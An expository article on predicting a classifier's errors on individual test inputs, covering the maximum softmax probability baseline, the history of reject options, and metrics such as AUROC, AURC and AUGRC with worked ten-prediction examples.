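# Predicting a Classifier's Errors on Single Test Samples, and the Predicted-Class Probability as Baseline

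## The prediction problem and the baseline

A classifier assigns each input to one class from a fixed list, such as sorting images of handwritten digits into the ten numerals. It learns from examples that people have already labelled, and even a good classifier gets some new inputs wrong. Error prediction is the task of judging whether a trained classifier's output for a single input is wrong, without knowing the true label. A hospital that reads scans with a classifier could use these predictions to send doubtful scans to a doctor. The simplest error predictor is the probability that the classifier gives to the class it chose, which most modern classifiers already compute.

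### Logits, softmax and the predicted class

A neural classifier works in two stages, which Shin and Kim (2026) describe for image models in *A Canary in the Neural Mine*. The first and much larger stage turns the input into a list of numbers called features. ViT-B/16, a widely used image network, produces 768 of them. The second stage is the last layer, which computes one weighted sum of the features for each class. These sums are raw scores called logits, which can be negative and have no fixed range. The class with the largest logit is the predicted class.

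A function called softmax turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ of $K$ classes into positive numbers that sum to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}}$$

Suppose a network with three classes computes logits of 3, 2 and 0 for a photograph. The exponentials of the logits add up to 28.47, and dividing each exponential by that sum gives the outputs.

| Class | Logit $z$ | $e^{z}$ | Softmax output |
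|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 3 | 20.09 | 0.705 |
| dog | 2 | 7.39 | 0.260 |
| fox | 0 | 1.00 | 0.035 |

The network predicts "cat", with a probability of 0.705. The outputs depend only on the gaps between logits, so logits of 13, 12 and 10 would give the same three probabilities, since the common factor cancels. The exponential also makes the outputs sensitive to changes in the logits. If the logit for "cat" rises from 3 to 4, its probability rises from 0.705 to 0.867. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attributed the frequent overconfidence of neural classifiers to the exponential's fast growth. When they fed random noise to a network trained on handwritten digits, the predicted digit had an average probability of 91%.

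### The task and the threshold rule

The correctness label is 1 if the predicted class equals the input's true class and 0 if not. If the photograph above actually shows a dog, its correctness label is 0. Some papers reverse the coding. For example, *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) defines a failure label that is 1 for errors.

The correctness label describes one classifier's prediction on one input. A second network with a different architecture, or just different weights, will get a different set of photographs wrong, so the label does not measure how hard a photograph is in general. This complicates comparisons between error predictors, because some of them require changes to the classifier's training, and the changed classifier makes different mistakes. Jaeger and colleagues point out that such a method could add errors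 that are easy to detect, which would make the classifier worse but improve the method's detection score.

Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) asked whether one can predict that a trained classifier "will make an error on a particular held-out test example". A held-out example is one that was not used in training. Its true class is known but is not given to the error predictor. It is used afterwards to check the prediction.

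They proposed the largest softmax output, $\max_k p_k$, as the baseline. This is the predicted-class probability, usually abbreviated as MSP (maximum softmax probability). To turn it into a decision, one fixes a threshold $\tau$, accepts the prediction if its MSP is at least $\tau$, and otherwise flags it as a likely error. In the example, the rule flags the "cat" prediction at a threshold of 0.8 and accepts it at 0.6. The best threshold depends on how harmful a missed error is compared with a needless check. Shin and Kim still call MSP the canonical baseline ten years later.

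MSP is the natural baseline to try first because it needs no training, no extra data and no second pass through the network. The same is true of other scores computed from the same outputs, such as the largest logit or the entropy of the softmax outputs, which measures how evenly the probability is spread over the classes. Many of the more elaborate methods need at least one of the three. ConfidNet, one of the methods that Jaeger and colleagues tested, trains an additional network part to estimate the probability of the true class. Shin and Kim's method stores features of the training images for comparison and tunes a weight on further labelled images. Monte Carlo dropout runs the same input through the network many times while randomly switching off some of the units, and Jaeger and colleagues used 50 runs per input. MSP also leaves the classifier unchanged, so the errors to be found stay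 the same. However, setting $\tau$ to keep the error rate of accepted predictions below a given level requires some labelled examples.

The baseline uses only the order of the predicted-class probabilities, so it can work even though the probability comes to 91% on pure noise. Errors should tend to get lower values than correct predictions. A wrong prediction at 86%, for example, does no harm if the correct ones are at 99%. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that the softmax probability is misleading when read on its own as a measure of confidence, but is generally lower for wrong predictions than for correct ones.

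### Three tasks that resemble error prediction

Hendrycks and Gimpel also asked whether an input comes from a different distribution than the training data, and they used the same score to answer this question and the first. This second task is called out-of-distribution detection. The idea is that a classifier should do well on inputs like its training data and badly on inputs unlike it, so detecting such unfamiliar inputs would amount to detecting errors.

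A network can classify a foreign input correctly and misclassify a familiar one, so detecting foreign inputs is a different task from predicting errors. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) brightened pictures from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour images in ten classes, and gave them to a trained network. One picture of a cat, at four times the normal brightness, looks like nothing in the training data, but the network still classified it as a cat. A detector of foreign inputs should reject that picture, while an error predictor should accept it. The network also classified an unaltered picture of a frog as a ship, an error that a detector of foreign inputs should not flag because the picture resembles the training data.

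Guérin and colleagues simulated a perfect detector of foreign inputs, one that rejects all of them and accepts everything else, and counted how many classification errors it caught for two networks and 27 test sets. It did best on pictures of classes that the network had never learned, since every prediction on such a picture is an error. In 18 experiments with these pictures, it caught a median of less than 93% of all errors, and it did worse on altered versions of familiar pictures. The exact figure depends on the proportion of foreign pictures. If a network errs on 6% of ordinary pictures and the test contains equally many foreign ones, the perfect detector catches about 94% of the errors. With only a tenth as many foreign pictures, its share falls to about 63%, and when they are rarer still, it misses most errors.

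It is also hard to define which inputs are foreign to a classifier. Jaeger and colleagues imagine a classifier that tells apes from bears and then receives pictures of ape breeds absent from its training data. People can disagree about whether these pictures are foreign. Only the correctness label is a matter of fact, because it records whether the classifier called them apes.

A classifier is calibrated when its stated probabilities match observed frequencies, so that about 80% of the predictions given 80% are correct. Jaeger and colleagues treat calibration as a use of confidence scores that is related to error prediction but independent of it. Two hypothetical classifiers, each correct on 90 of 100 inputs, illustrate the difference. The first gives every prediction a probability of 90%. It is perfectly calibrated but useless for error prediction, because any threshold accepts either all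 100 predictions or none. The second gives 99% to its 90 correct predictions and 97% to its 10 wrong ones. It is poorly calibrated, since none of the predictions at 97% are correct, but a threshold of 98% separates all the correct predictions from the wrong ones.

One can also try to estimate a classifier's accuracy over a whole dataset without labels, for instance to notice that a deployed system has begun to do worse. In the experiment with brightened images, the network classified 93.7% of the original images correctly, and 80.4% after their brightness was doubled. An exact estimate of 80.4% would solve the dataset problem without identifying any of the roughly 1,960 wrong predictions among the 10,000 test images. Conversely, a score that ranks every error below every correct prediction does not show whether the errors make up the lowest 5% or the lowest 40%. Guérin and colleagues grant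 that a drop in accuracy over time is worth detecting, but set it aside as a different problem because it concerns sets of inputs.

### Rejection before neural baselines

The threshold rule is much older than the 2016 paper. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions*, Chow (1957) studied machines that read printed characters, which could be distorted by worn type and electrical noise. He allowed the machine to reject a character, and looked for the system with the lowest error rate at a given rejection rate. VisionBib's bibliography *General Character Recognition Issues* lists this paper as the first to introduce rejection in classification. Others date the idea to a second paper by Chow, published in 1970. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* credits that paper with the cost-based version. Dalitz, in an account of rejection for nearest-neighbour classifiers,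 describes the 1970 rule as choosing a threshold and rejecting a pattern whose class probability falls below it.

By the 1980s practitioners knew the rule. Hjort (1986), in *Notes on the Theory of Statistical Symbol Recognition*, described the theory behind a Norwegian system that read symbols on maps. His classifier had one decision for each class and another, "doubt", which it chose whenever the largest class probability did not exceed a threshold set by the loss assigned to doubting. Hjort covered symbols that belong to no class and the estimation of overall error rates in separate chapters, so he had already made two of the three distinctions above.

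This has the same form as the 2016 baseline, but the probabilities differ. Chow assumed that the true class probabilities were known, and Hjort began with the same ideal case before turning to estimates. The baseline uses a fitted network's softmax outputs, and the softmax formula does not guarantee that these equal the true class probabilities.

Two papers from the 1990s tested whether such numbers could still separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Solving Multiclass Learning Problems via Error-Correcting Output Codes* (1995), Dietterich and Bakiri described a machine that reads postal codes, routes an envelope when the estimated probabilities are strong, and otherwise hands it to a person. To check a confidence score, they drew a rejection curve. They raised the confidence threshold in steps, each time plotting the share of test cases rejected against the share of the remaining cases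 that the classifier got right. If the score is useful, the curve rises. A flat stretch means that confidence there is unrelated to correctness, and a falling stretch means that the two are inversely related. Most of their curves rose smoothly, but one network's curve fell at high rejection rates, and they could not explain why.

For ordinary networks with one output per class, they measured confidence as the gap between the highest and second-highest outputs, already a common measure at the time. In the three-class example, the gap is 0.705 minus 0.260, or 0.445. The gap and the predicted-class probability always rank inputs the same way when there are two classes whose probabilities sum to one, but they can disagree when there are three. For example, outputs of 0.50, 0.45 and 0.05 have a higher top probability than outputs of 0.48, 0.26 and 0.26, but a smaller gap.

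Work in speech recognition came even closer to the later set-up. In *Confidence Measures for Hybrid HMM/ANN Speech Recognition* (1997), Williams and Renals used a recogniser whose neural network estimated the probability of each phone, or speech sound, in every short slice of audio. They built several confidence measures from these probabilities, and marked each recognised word and phone correct or incorrect by comparing the output with a reference transcript. They then balanced the correct and incorrect groups, so that guessing would be wrong 50% of the time, and tried a range of thresholds on the measures. For phones, the best measure was the average log probability of the recognised phone over its duration. It misjudged correctness in 22% of cases when the recogniser worked on phones alone, and in 26% when the recogniser also used a dictionary and a word grammar.

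For whole words, a count of the competing hypotheses that the recogniser still had open worked better than the network's probabilities, reaching 27%. Williams and Renals suspected that crude entries in the pronunciation dictionary were to blame. In their recording of "usual", the dictionary entry included a vowel that the speaker had barely pronounced, so the word got a low score even though it was recognised correctly. They saw it as an advantage that their approach needed no additional model, whereas older recognisers required a separate "garbage" model to make their scores comparable between utterances.

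The task has several names because several fields arrived at it separately. Papers on image classifiers call it misclassification detection, failure prediction or failure detection. Speech researchers called it hypothesis verification, and Guérin and colleagues coined "out-of-model-scope detection". The terms selective classification, selective prediction and the older "reject option" describe a classifier that answers only when its confidence score is high enough and otherwise abstains. *probly* (2026), which presents a software library for measuring uncertainty, lists selective prediction as one of that field's standard tasks, separate from out-of-distribution detection. The baseline also has other names, including softmax response and maximum softmax response. Jaeger and colleagues counted four research fields that all claimed to detect a classifier's failures, each with its own metrics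 and baselines, and found that technically very similar methods had never been compared with one another.

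## How error predictions are scored against correctness labels

Testing an error predictor means comparing its confidence scores on held-out inputs with the correctness labels. Accuracy, the share of the classifier's predictions that the error predictor correctly identifies as right or wrong, is misleading when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel's digit classifier got 1.69% of its test images wrong, so an error predictor that never flags anything would be right about 98.3% of those images and miss every error. Accuracy also requires a fixed threshold, and different users will want different ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore used measures that summarise performance across all thresholds.

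Such measures need only the order of the predictions by confidence and the correctness label of each. The ten predictions below run from most to least confident, with C for a correct prediction and E for an error:

C C E C C C E C C E

The classifier is right on seven of the ten samples, so its accuracy is 0.7. A perfect confidence score would rank all three errors last, but this score ranks one of them third.

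### AUROC

Suppose a threshold accepts the first six predictions and flags the last four, which are E, C, C and E. It catches two of the three errors, a true positive rate of 0.667. It also wrongly flags two of the seven correct predictions, a false positive rate of 0.286. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate for every threshold. AUROC is the area under this curve, and it equals the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn error:

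$$\mathrm{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_C\,n_E}\sum_{i\ \text{correct}}\ \sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \mathbf{1}[s_i > s_j]$$

Here $s_i$ is the confidence score of prediction $i$, $n_C$ and $n_E$ are the numbers of correct and wrong predictions, and a tied pair counts as one half. The example has 7 × 3 = 21 pairs. Two correct predictions rank above the error in third place, five above the error in seventh place, and all seven above the error in last place. So 14 pairs are in the right order, and AUROC is 14/21, or 0.667. A random order gives 0.5 on average and a perfect one gives 1. The result is the same whether errors or correct predictions are the "positive" class, the one the detector looks for.

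AUROC does not change merely because errors become more or less common. For this reason, *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests detectors of faulty requests that language models send to other software, calls AUROC a reliable measure for comparing models with different error rates.

However, the same property hides how many false alarms a user will face. Suppose a threshold catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 5% of correct predictions. If 1,000 of 10,000 predictions are wrong, it flags 900 errors and 450 correct predictions, so two-thirds of the flags are justified. If only 100 are wrong, it flags 90 errors and 495 correct predictions, so about 15% of the flags are justified. Both cases give the same point on the ROC curve. *Robust Deep Learning for Autonomous Driving* (2022) similarly argues that when errors are rare, AUROC can be close to 100% and barely drop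 when an error is badly ranked. For example, an error with higher confidence than 100 of 9,900 correct predictions is still ranked correctly in 99% of its pairs. But a reviewer who starts with the least confident predictions must check those 100 correct ones before reaching the error.

### AUPR

Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are actually wrong, and recall is the share of errors that the threshold flags. The precision-recall curve plots one against the other, and AUPR is the area under it. A common way to compute this area is average precision, which takes the precision at the moment each error turns up and averages over the errors:

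$$\mathrm{AP} = \frac{1}{n_E}\sum_{j\ \text{wrong}} \frac{\text{errors among the predictions flagged up to } j}{\text{predictions flagged up to } j}$$

With errors as the positive class, flagging starts from the least confident prediction. In the example, the first, fourth and eighth flagged predictions are errors, so precision at those points is 1/1, 2/4 and 3/8. These average 0.625. A random order would give roughly 0.3, the share of errors.

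When correct predictions are the positive class, the count starts from the most confident prediction. The precisions at the seven correct predictions are 1, 1, 3/4, 4/5, 5/6, 6/8 and 7/9, which average 0.844, compared with a chance level of 0.7. The same ranking therefore has two AUPR values, and each has to be compared with its own chance level. For the digit classifier above, a random score would have an AUPR of about 98.3% when correct predictions are positive and only 1.7% when errors are. Hendrycks and Gimpel reported both AUPR values because AUPR, unlike AUROC, depends on how rare the positive class is.

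This sensitivity makes it hard to compare classifiers by AUPR. *Ensemble Distribution Distillation* (2019) points out that AUPR for errors can rise either because the confidence score has improved or because the classifier makes more errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* divides AUPR by its chance level, which gives 2.1 in the example. Every random score then has a value of 1, but the best possible value still varies with the error rate, from 3.3 when 30% of predictions are wrong to 20 when 5% are.

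### Risk, coverage and the areas under their curves

The other measures follow what happens as a user accepts more and more predictions, beginning with the most confident. Coverage is the share of predictions that the user accepts, and selective risk is the error rate among them. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, added a third quantity, generalized risk, which is the share of all predictions that are both wrong and accepted. Let $e_i$ be 1 if the prediction in place $i$ is wrong and 0 if it is correct. After the user has accepted the first $k$ of $n$ predictions, selective risk $R_k$ and generalized risk $G_k$ are

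$$R_k = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i, \qquad G_k = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{k} e_i$$

| Predictions accepted | Latest one | Errors accepted | Selective risk | Generalized risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | C | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | E | 1 | 0.333 | 0.1 |
| 4 | C | 1 | 0.250 | 0.1 |
| 5 | C | 1 | 0.200 | 0.1 |
| 6 | C | 1 | 0.167 | 0.1 |
| 7 | E | 2 | 0.286 | 0.2 |
| 8 | C | 2 | 0.250 | 0.2 |
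| 9 | C | 2 | 0.222 | 0.2 |
| 10 | E | 3 | 0.300 | 0.3 |

The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage. It shows the same information as the rejection curve that Dietterich and Bakiri drew in 1995, with both axes reversed. AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve, is the average of the selective risks, and AUGRC is the average of the generalized risks:

$$\mathrm{AURC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} R_k, \qquad \mathrm{AUGRC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=1}^{n} G_k$$

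In the example, AURC is 0.201 and AUGRC is 0.13, and lower is better for both. Some papers, such as *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025), plot accuracy instead of risk, and the area under that curve is one minus AURC.

Even a perfect confidence score has an AURC above zero if the classifier makes errors, because at full coverage the user accepts all of them. If the three errors in the example were ranked last, AURC would be 0.065. Excess AURC subtracts this best possible value, which leaves 0.136. Traub and colleagues credit both AURC and excess AURC to a 2018 paper by Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv. The subtraction was supposed to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy, so that the measure would reflect only the quality of the ranking.

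Excess AURC still partly depends on the classifier's accuracy, as a random score shows. In a large test set with accuracy $a$, a random order has a selective risk of $1-a$ at every coverage, so its AURC is also $1-a$. The best possible AURC is $(1-a) + a\ln a$. Subtracting this from $1-a$ gives the random score an excess AURC of $-a\ln a$, which is 0.049 for a classifier with 95% accuracy and 0.250 for one with 70%, although the ranking is equally useless in both cases. Cattelan and Silva proposed dividing the excess by its value for a random order, so that 0 is perfect and 1 is random. The example then scores 0.58.

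AUGRC has a simpler relation to accuracy. Draw two predictions at random from a large set without ties, and use the confidence of the first as the threshold. AUGRC is the probability that the second is wrong and has a confidence above this threshold. This can happen in two ways:

- Both predictions are wrong, which has probability $(1-a)^2$, and the second is the more confident one, which happens half the time.
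- The first is correct and the second is wrong, which has probability $a(1-a)$, and the wrong one is more confident, which has probability $1-\mathrm{AUROC}$.

Adding the two gives the formula that Traub and colleagues derived by integration:

$$\mathrm{AUGRC} = (1-\mathrm{AUROC})\,a(1-a) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1-a)^2$$

For the example, the formula gives 0.07 + 0.045 = 0.115, while the table gave 0.13. The table's count is higher because it also pairs each prediction with itself, and an error always passes a threshold equal to its own confidence. This adds $(1-a)/(2n)$, or 0.015 here. *How Many Labels Does Model Choice Need?* (Kuboyama, 2026) avoids the excess by joining the points of the curve with straight lines, which gives exactly 0.115, and notes that the choice of method can change which classifier scores better. The excess is the same for all confidence scores on one classifier. With 10,000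 test inputs and an error rate of 5%, it is only 0.0000025, so the choice matters mainly for small test sets.

### The dispute over confident errors

An error in place $r$ raises the selective risk at every coverage from $r/n$ upwards, by $1/k$ when the user has accepted $k$ predictions. It raises generalized risk by $1/n$ over the same range. Its contributions to the two areas are

$$\text{to AURC: } \frac{1}{n}\sum_{k=r}^{n}\frac{1}{k}, \qquad \text{to AUGRC: } \frac{n-r+1}{n^2}$$

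In the example, the error in third place adds 0.143 to AURC and the error in last place adds 0.010, a ratio of 14 to 1. The same two errors add 0.08 and 0.01 to AUGRC, a ratio of 8 to 1. The difference between these ratios grows with the size of the test set. Among 10,000 predictions, an error in tenth place adds about 135 times as much to AURC as one in 9,500th place, but only about 20 times as much to AUGRC.

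Traub and colleagues consider AURC's weighting excessive and attribute it to averaging selective risk over thresholds. Selective risk is the conditional probability that a prediction is wrong, given that the system has accepted it. They regard this as the right number for a patient whose scan has passed a fixed threshold. But someone comparing methods in general wants to know how often the system will let an error through, before knowing which inputs it will accept. This is the joint probability of error and acceptance, called generalized risk.

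AURC can therefore improve when the ranking gets worse. Suppose the ten predictions came in the order C C C C E E C E C C. AUROC falls from 0.667 to 0.619 and AUGRC worsens from 0.13 to 0.14, but AURC improves from 0.201 to 0.183 because the first error now comes in fifth place. Traub and colleagues found a similar example with 20 predictions, in which accuracy and AUROC both fell while AURC improved.

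They also found such a reversal in real data. On the CIFAR-10 test images, they compared the score of DeepGamblers, a classifier that learns during training when to abstain, with the entropy of averaged Monte Carlo dropout outputs. DeepGamblers had higher accuracy and AUROC, but the dropout entropy had the better AURC. DeepGamblers made 446 errors, and a few very confident ones caused the reversal. Four of these produced the first peaks in its risk curve. The images behind these errors were ambiguous or mislabelled in the dataset. In such a case AURC partly measures labelling mistakes, and a good classifier is likely to be confident on the images that people mislabelled.

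Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six datasets, and replacing AURC with AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. The objection to AURC is older than their paper. *LxCIM* (2025) cites a 2016 complaint that curves of accuracy against the share of predictions made put too much emphasis on confident predictions.

One argument for AURC is that it combines the classifier's errors and their ranking in one number, without anyone having to choose the weighting between them. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it for this reason in 2022, though three of the four later co-authored the paper that proposes AUGRC. For a user who plans to automate only the most confident fifth of cases, only errors in that fifth matter. Such a user might also prefer AURC's weighting, but can look directly at the selective risk at 20% coverage, which is zero in the example. Neither area shows this.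 Traub and colleagues recommend selective risk for systems with a fixed threshold, and suggest a partial AUGRC when only some coverages are relevant.

The area under the curve and a single point on it can also rank confidence scores differently. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (2026) describes a score that is best at coverages of 50–70% but inferior at 80%. Despite its good area under the curve, it is the wrong choice for someone who accepts 80% of predictions. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), on identifying molecules from mass spectra, therefore reports both the area and the coverage a method achieves at a given target risk. In the ten-prediction example, a user who tolerates a selective risk of 20% can accept six predictions, but only two if the limit is 10%.

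None of the formulas above accounts for how harmful an error is. *UtilityBench* (2026), which measures the usefulness of language models when some errors are more harmful than others, proves that two systems can have equal AURC and equal excess AURC although one of them is more confident in its more harmful errors. The same holds for any measure that depends only on the order of correct and wrong predictions, including AUROC. Suppose the error ranked third by confidence causes 10 units of harm and the one ranked last causes 1. If the two errors swap places, the measures stay the same, but the average harm from accepted errors per input, taken over all coverages, falls by 0.63 units. Traub and colleagues allow the 0 or 1 in generalized risk to be replaced with the harm each error causes.

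### Comparing different classifiers

Error-prediction scores are harder to compare when the methods use different classifiers, because each classifier has its own correctness labels. *Pitfalls of In-Domain Uncertainty Estimation and Ensembling in Deep Learning* (Ashukha, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2020) therefore concludes that one cannot directly compare AUROC or AUPR for errors between models. The paper reports that this problem does not arise in many tests of out-of-distribution detection, where the inputs and labels are the same for every model.

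To see how far the comparison can go wrong, suppose a second classifier behaves like the one in the ten-prediction example but also gets the inputs in eighth and ninth place wrong. Its list is C C E C C C E E E E.

| Measure | Original classifier | Less accurate classifier | Which looks better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.700 | 0.500 | original |
| AUROC | 0.667 | 0.880 | less accurate |
| Average precision for errors | 0.625 | 0.925 | less accurate |
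| Excess AURC | 0.136 | 0.078 | less accurate |
| AURC | 0.201 | 0.256 | original |
| AUGRC | 0.130 | 0.180 | original |

The second classifier is worse for any user because it makes all of the first one's errors at the same confidence, plus two more. Its AUROC is still higher because the new errors have low confidence and are easy to detect. This limits the claim that AUROC suits comparisons between models with different error rates. AUROC is unaffected if errors become more frequent and their typical confidence stays the same, but classifiers usually differ in both the number of errors and their confidence.

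Researchers have handled differences in correctness labels between classifiers in several ways. The simplest is to compare confidence scores, such as the predicted-class probability and the entropy of the same softmax outputs, on one fixed classifier. The correctness labels are then identical, and AUROC is a fair measure. AUGRC ranks the scores in the same order as AUROC, since accuracy is a constant in its formula. AURC may rank them differently because of the weight it gives to confident errors.

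If a method requires changing the classifier, Jaeger and colleagues argue that a single metric should evaluate the classifier and its confidence score together, because preventing an error and detecting it serve the same purpose. They also keep the architecture and training procedure the same wherever possible, so that remaining differences in accuracy come from the method. Traub and colleagues accept the argument for joint evaluation but use AUGRC, which always improves when accuracy or AUROC rises and the other stays fixed.

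A combined score doesn't show whether an improvement came from better accuracy or better error prediction. For a classifier with 95% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.93, one more percentage point of accuracy improves AUGRC about as much as raising AUROC to 0.953. A paper on error prediction could therefore report a better AUGRC without having improved error prediction. *Asymmetric Duos* (2025), which adds a small second model to a large one, addresses the same problem with AURC by testing a variant in which the second model contributes only to the uncertainty estimate. AURC still improved, so the gain did not come from accuracy alone. Reporting accuracy and AUROC next to the combined score also helps separate the two effects and requires no extra experiment, but readers then have to weigh the two numbers themselves.

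### Scoring the probability itself

Every measure so far stays the same if one halves all the confidence scores, since this does not change their order. That is a problem if someone wants to use the number as a probability, for example to decide whether a 3% chance of error justifies a second opinion. In that case one can apply a proper scoring rule to the correctness labels. A scoring rule is proper if stating the true probability gives the best score on average. The Brier score is a common one. With $q_i$ as the stated probability that prediction $i$ is correct and $z_i$ as its correctness label, it is

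$$\mathrm{Brier} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(q_i - z_i)^2$$

Lower is better. The logarithmic score, which averages $-\ln$ of the probability given to what actually happened, is another.

A proper scoring rule measures ranking and calibration together. The two hypothetical classifiers from the discussion of calibration were each correct on 90 of 100 inputs. The one that gave every prediction 90% has a Brier score of 0.090 and an AUROC of 0.5. The other, which gave 99% to its correct predictions and 97% to its wrong ones, has a slightly worse Brier score of 0.094, although its AUROC is 1. Jaeger and colleagues object to using proper scoring rules to evaluate error detection because the rules mix ranking with calibration. They add that these rules cannot be applied to confidence scores that are not probabilities, such as distances or logits.

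Their objection concerns the ranking of error predictors and does not apply to someone who needs the probability. Calibration is also easier to repair than the ability to separate correct predictions from wrong ones. With some labelled examples, one can learn that the second classifier is wrong when it gives 97% and correct when it gives 99%. Replacing those numbers with 0% and 100% reduces its Brier score to zero. Such a replacement cannot help the first classifier, because it gives all its predictions the same number.

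The result also depends on which event the rule scores. Many papers apply the Brier or logarithmic score to all class probabilities, so the result reflects how the classifier divides the remaining probability among the classes it did not choose. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a test of image classifiers that combines confidence with distances between features, reports this all-class version for the classifier. For the combined scores, which are meant as probabilities of error, it reports the Brier score on errors, separately from AUROC and AURC.

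### Test sets with few errors

An AUROC of 0.667 is weak evidence that a score beats chance when there are only three errors. There are 120 ways to place three errors in a ranking of ten samples, and 31 of them give an AUROC of at least 0.667, so a score with no information would do this well about a quarter of the time. The Wilcoxon rank-sum test applies the same reasoning to larger samples, and Hendrycks and Gimpel used it to check that their AUROC values differed from chance.

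AUROC can be imprecise even on a large test set if the classifier makes few errors. AUROC is the average, over all errors, of the share of correct predictions that rank above the error. Correct predictions are usually plentiful, so the number of errors limits the precision. If the shares have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard error of AUROC is roughly 0.1 divided by the square root of the number of errors. The digit classifier made 169 errors on 10,000 images, so the standard error is about 0.008. On 1,000 images it would make about 17 errors, and the standard error would be about 0.024, which is larger than many differences between competing methods.

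AURC has the further difficulty that it depends heavily on a few confident errors. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, published at a conference in 2025, worked out what the AURC of a finite test set estimates. In an unlimited population, an error that is more confident than a share $G$ of all predictions has the weight

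$$\alpha = -\ln(1-G)$$

The AURC weight is 0.69 for an error of median confidence, 2.3 at the 90th percentile and 4.6 at the 99th, and it grows without limit. The corresponding weight in AUGRC is $G$, which never exceeds 1. Each error's percentile can only be estimated from a finite test set, and this matters most at the highest percentiles, where the AURC weight changes fastest. According to Zhou and colleagues, the squared error of an estimated AURC weight is about $G/(n(1-G)+1)$. With 1,000 test inputs, the estimate is typically off by about 0.03 at the median and 0.3 at the 99th percentile.

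Researchers proved that the usual formula for the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is biased in general but approaches the true value as the number of test inputs $n$ grows, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as $\sqrt{\ln n / n}$. To test this, they divided the test sets of image and text classifiers into batches of 8 to 1,024 inputs and compared each batch's AURC with that of the full set. The error fell steadily as the batches grew. An older approximation from *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* remained too low, and doubling it tended to make it too high. These results support the usual formula, but a small test set can still give a misleading value if it contains one very confident error.

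The bootstrap is a practical way to measure the uncertainty. One draws a new test set of the same size from the old one, with replacement, recomputes the measure, and repeats this many times. *Not Just How Much, But Where* obtains 95% intervals for its areas from 200 such draws. Two confidence scores for one classifier should be compared on the same draws, because both are judged against the same errors and much of the noise cancels. Traub and colleagues used 500 draws to check their rankings of confidence scores and found most differences statistically significant. However, their significance test treated the draws as separate observations, even though one can make any number of draws from the same test set. Their result shows that the rankings are stable under resampling, which is weaker than showing that a fresh test set would confirm them.

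How a paper computes AURC also makes more difference on small test sets. In the example, the average over all ten coverages is 0.201. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area under them by the width of the coverage range, which would give 0.206. Stopping at 70% coverage gives 0.177. Ties in confidence also affect AURC, and they are common when many softmax outputs round to exactly 1. If the second and third predictions in the example had the same confidence, AURC would be 0.201 or 0.251, depending on which came first in the file. *ShiftGuard* averages over the possible orders, which would give 0.226.

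Papers do not always specify which version of AURC they used. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026) describes an attempt to reproduce published AURC values for a language model's answers to 300 problems. One reported value, 0.311, was consistent with a curve that stopped at 73.7% coverage, but the reported best possible value, 0.068, was not, because a perfect ranking would score only about 0.01 on such a curve. The reproduction therefore computed AURC on both the full and the shortened curve. For one combination of model and dataset, the original paper's claim held only on the shortened curve.

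A similar issue arises when a test set is divided among several classifiers. In the Pap smear study, five classifiers each classified a fifth of the images, with a separate probability correction for each classifier. A confidence of 0.9 therefore does not mean quite the same thing from one classifier to the next, and the AURC of the pooled predictions can differ appreciably from the average of the five separate values. *Calibrated selective prediction using deep ensembles for thyroid nodule ultrasound classification* (2026) computes AURC and AUGRC separately for each 1,000-image part of its test set.

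Labels can be expensive, especially when a doctor has to provide them, and Kuboyama asked how many are needed to find which of several candidates has the lowest AUGRC on a given test set. Comparing accuracy requires labels only for inputs on which the candidates predict different classes, because on the rest they are all right or all wrong together. Comparing AUGRC can require labels for the rest too, since one candidate may accept an error early and another late. In 108 comparisons on nine datasets, labels for the inputs on which the candidates disagreed were always enough to identify the most accurate candidate, but never the one with the lowest AUGRC. In 96 of the comparisons, labelling a fifth of the inputs could not have been enough to identify the lowest AUGRC, whichever inputs a researcher chose. With pretrained image classifiers and 10,000 test images, identifying the best confidence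 score with certainty required between 68% and 91% of the labels. Accepting any score within 0.0005 of the lowest AUGRC reduced this to between 50% and 67%.

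## What theory says the predicted-class probability can tell

If a network's softmax outputs equal the true class probabilities, the maximum softmax probability (MSP) is the chance that its prediction is correct, and no other score computed from the same input can rank the network's predictions better. Real outputs are only estimates, though, and most of the theory concerns how much of this still holds when they are wrong.

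### The ideal case and Chow's rule

Let $\eta_k(x)$ be the true probability that an input $x$ belongs to class $k$. It can lie between 0 and 1 because an input may not settle its own class. For example, 60% of the people who draw a certain smudged stroke may mean a 1 and 40% a 7. Let $p_k(x)$ be the softmax outputs and $\hat y$ the predicted class. If $p_k(x) = \eta_k(x)$ for every class, then

$$P(\text{correct} \mid x) = \eta_{\hat y}(x) = p_{\hat y}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$$

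The first step holds because a prediction is correct exactly when the true class is $\hat y$, the second by assumption, and the third because the network predicts the class with the largest output.

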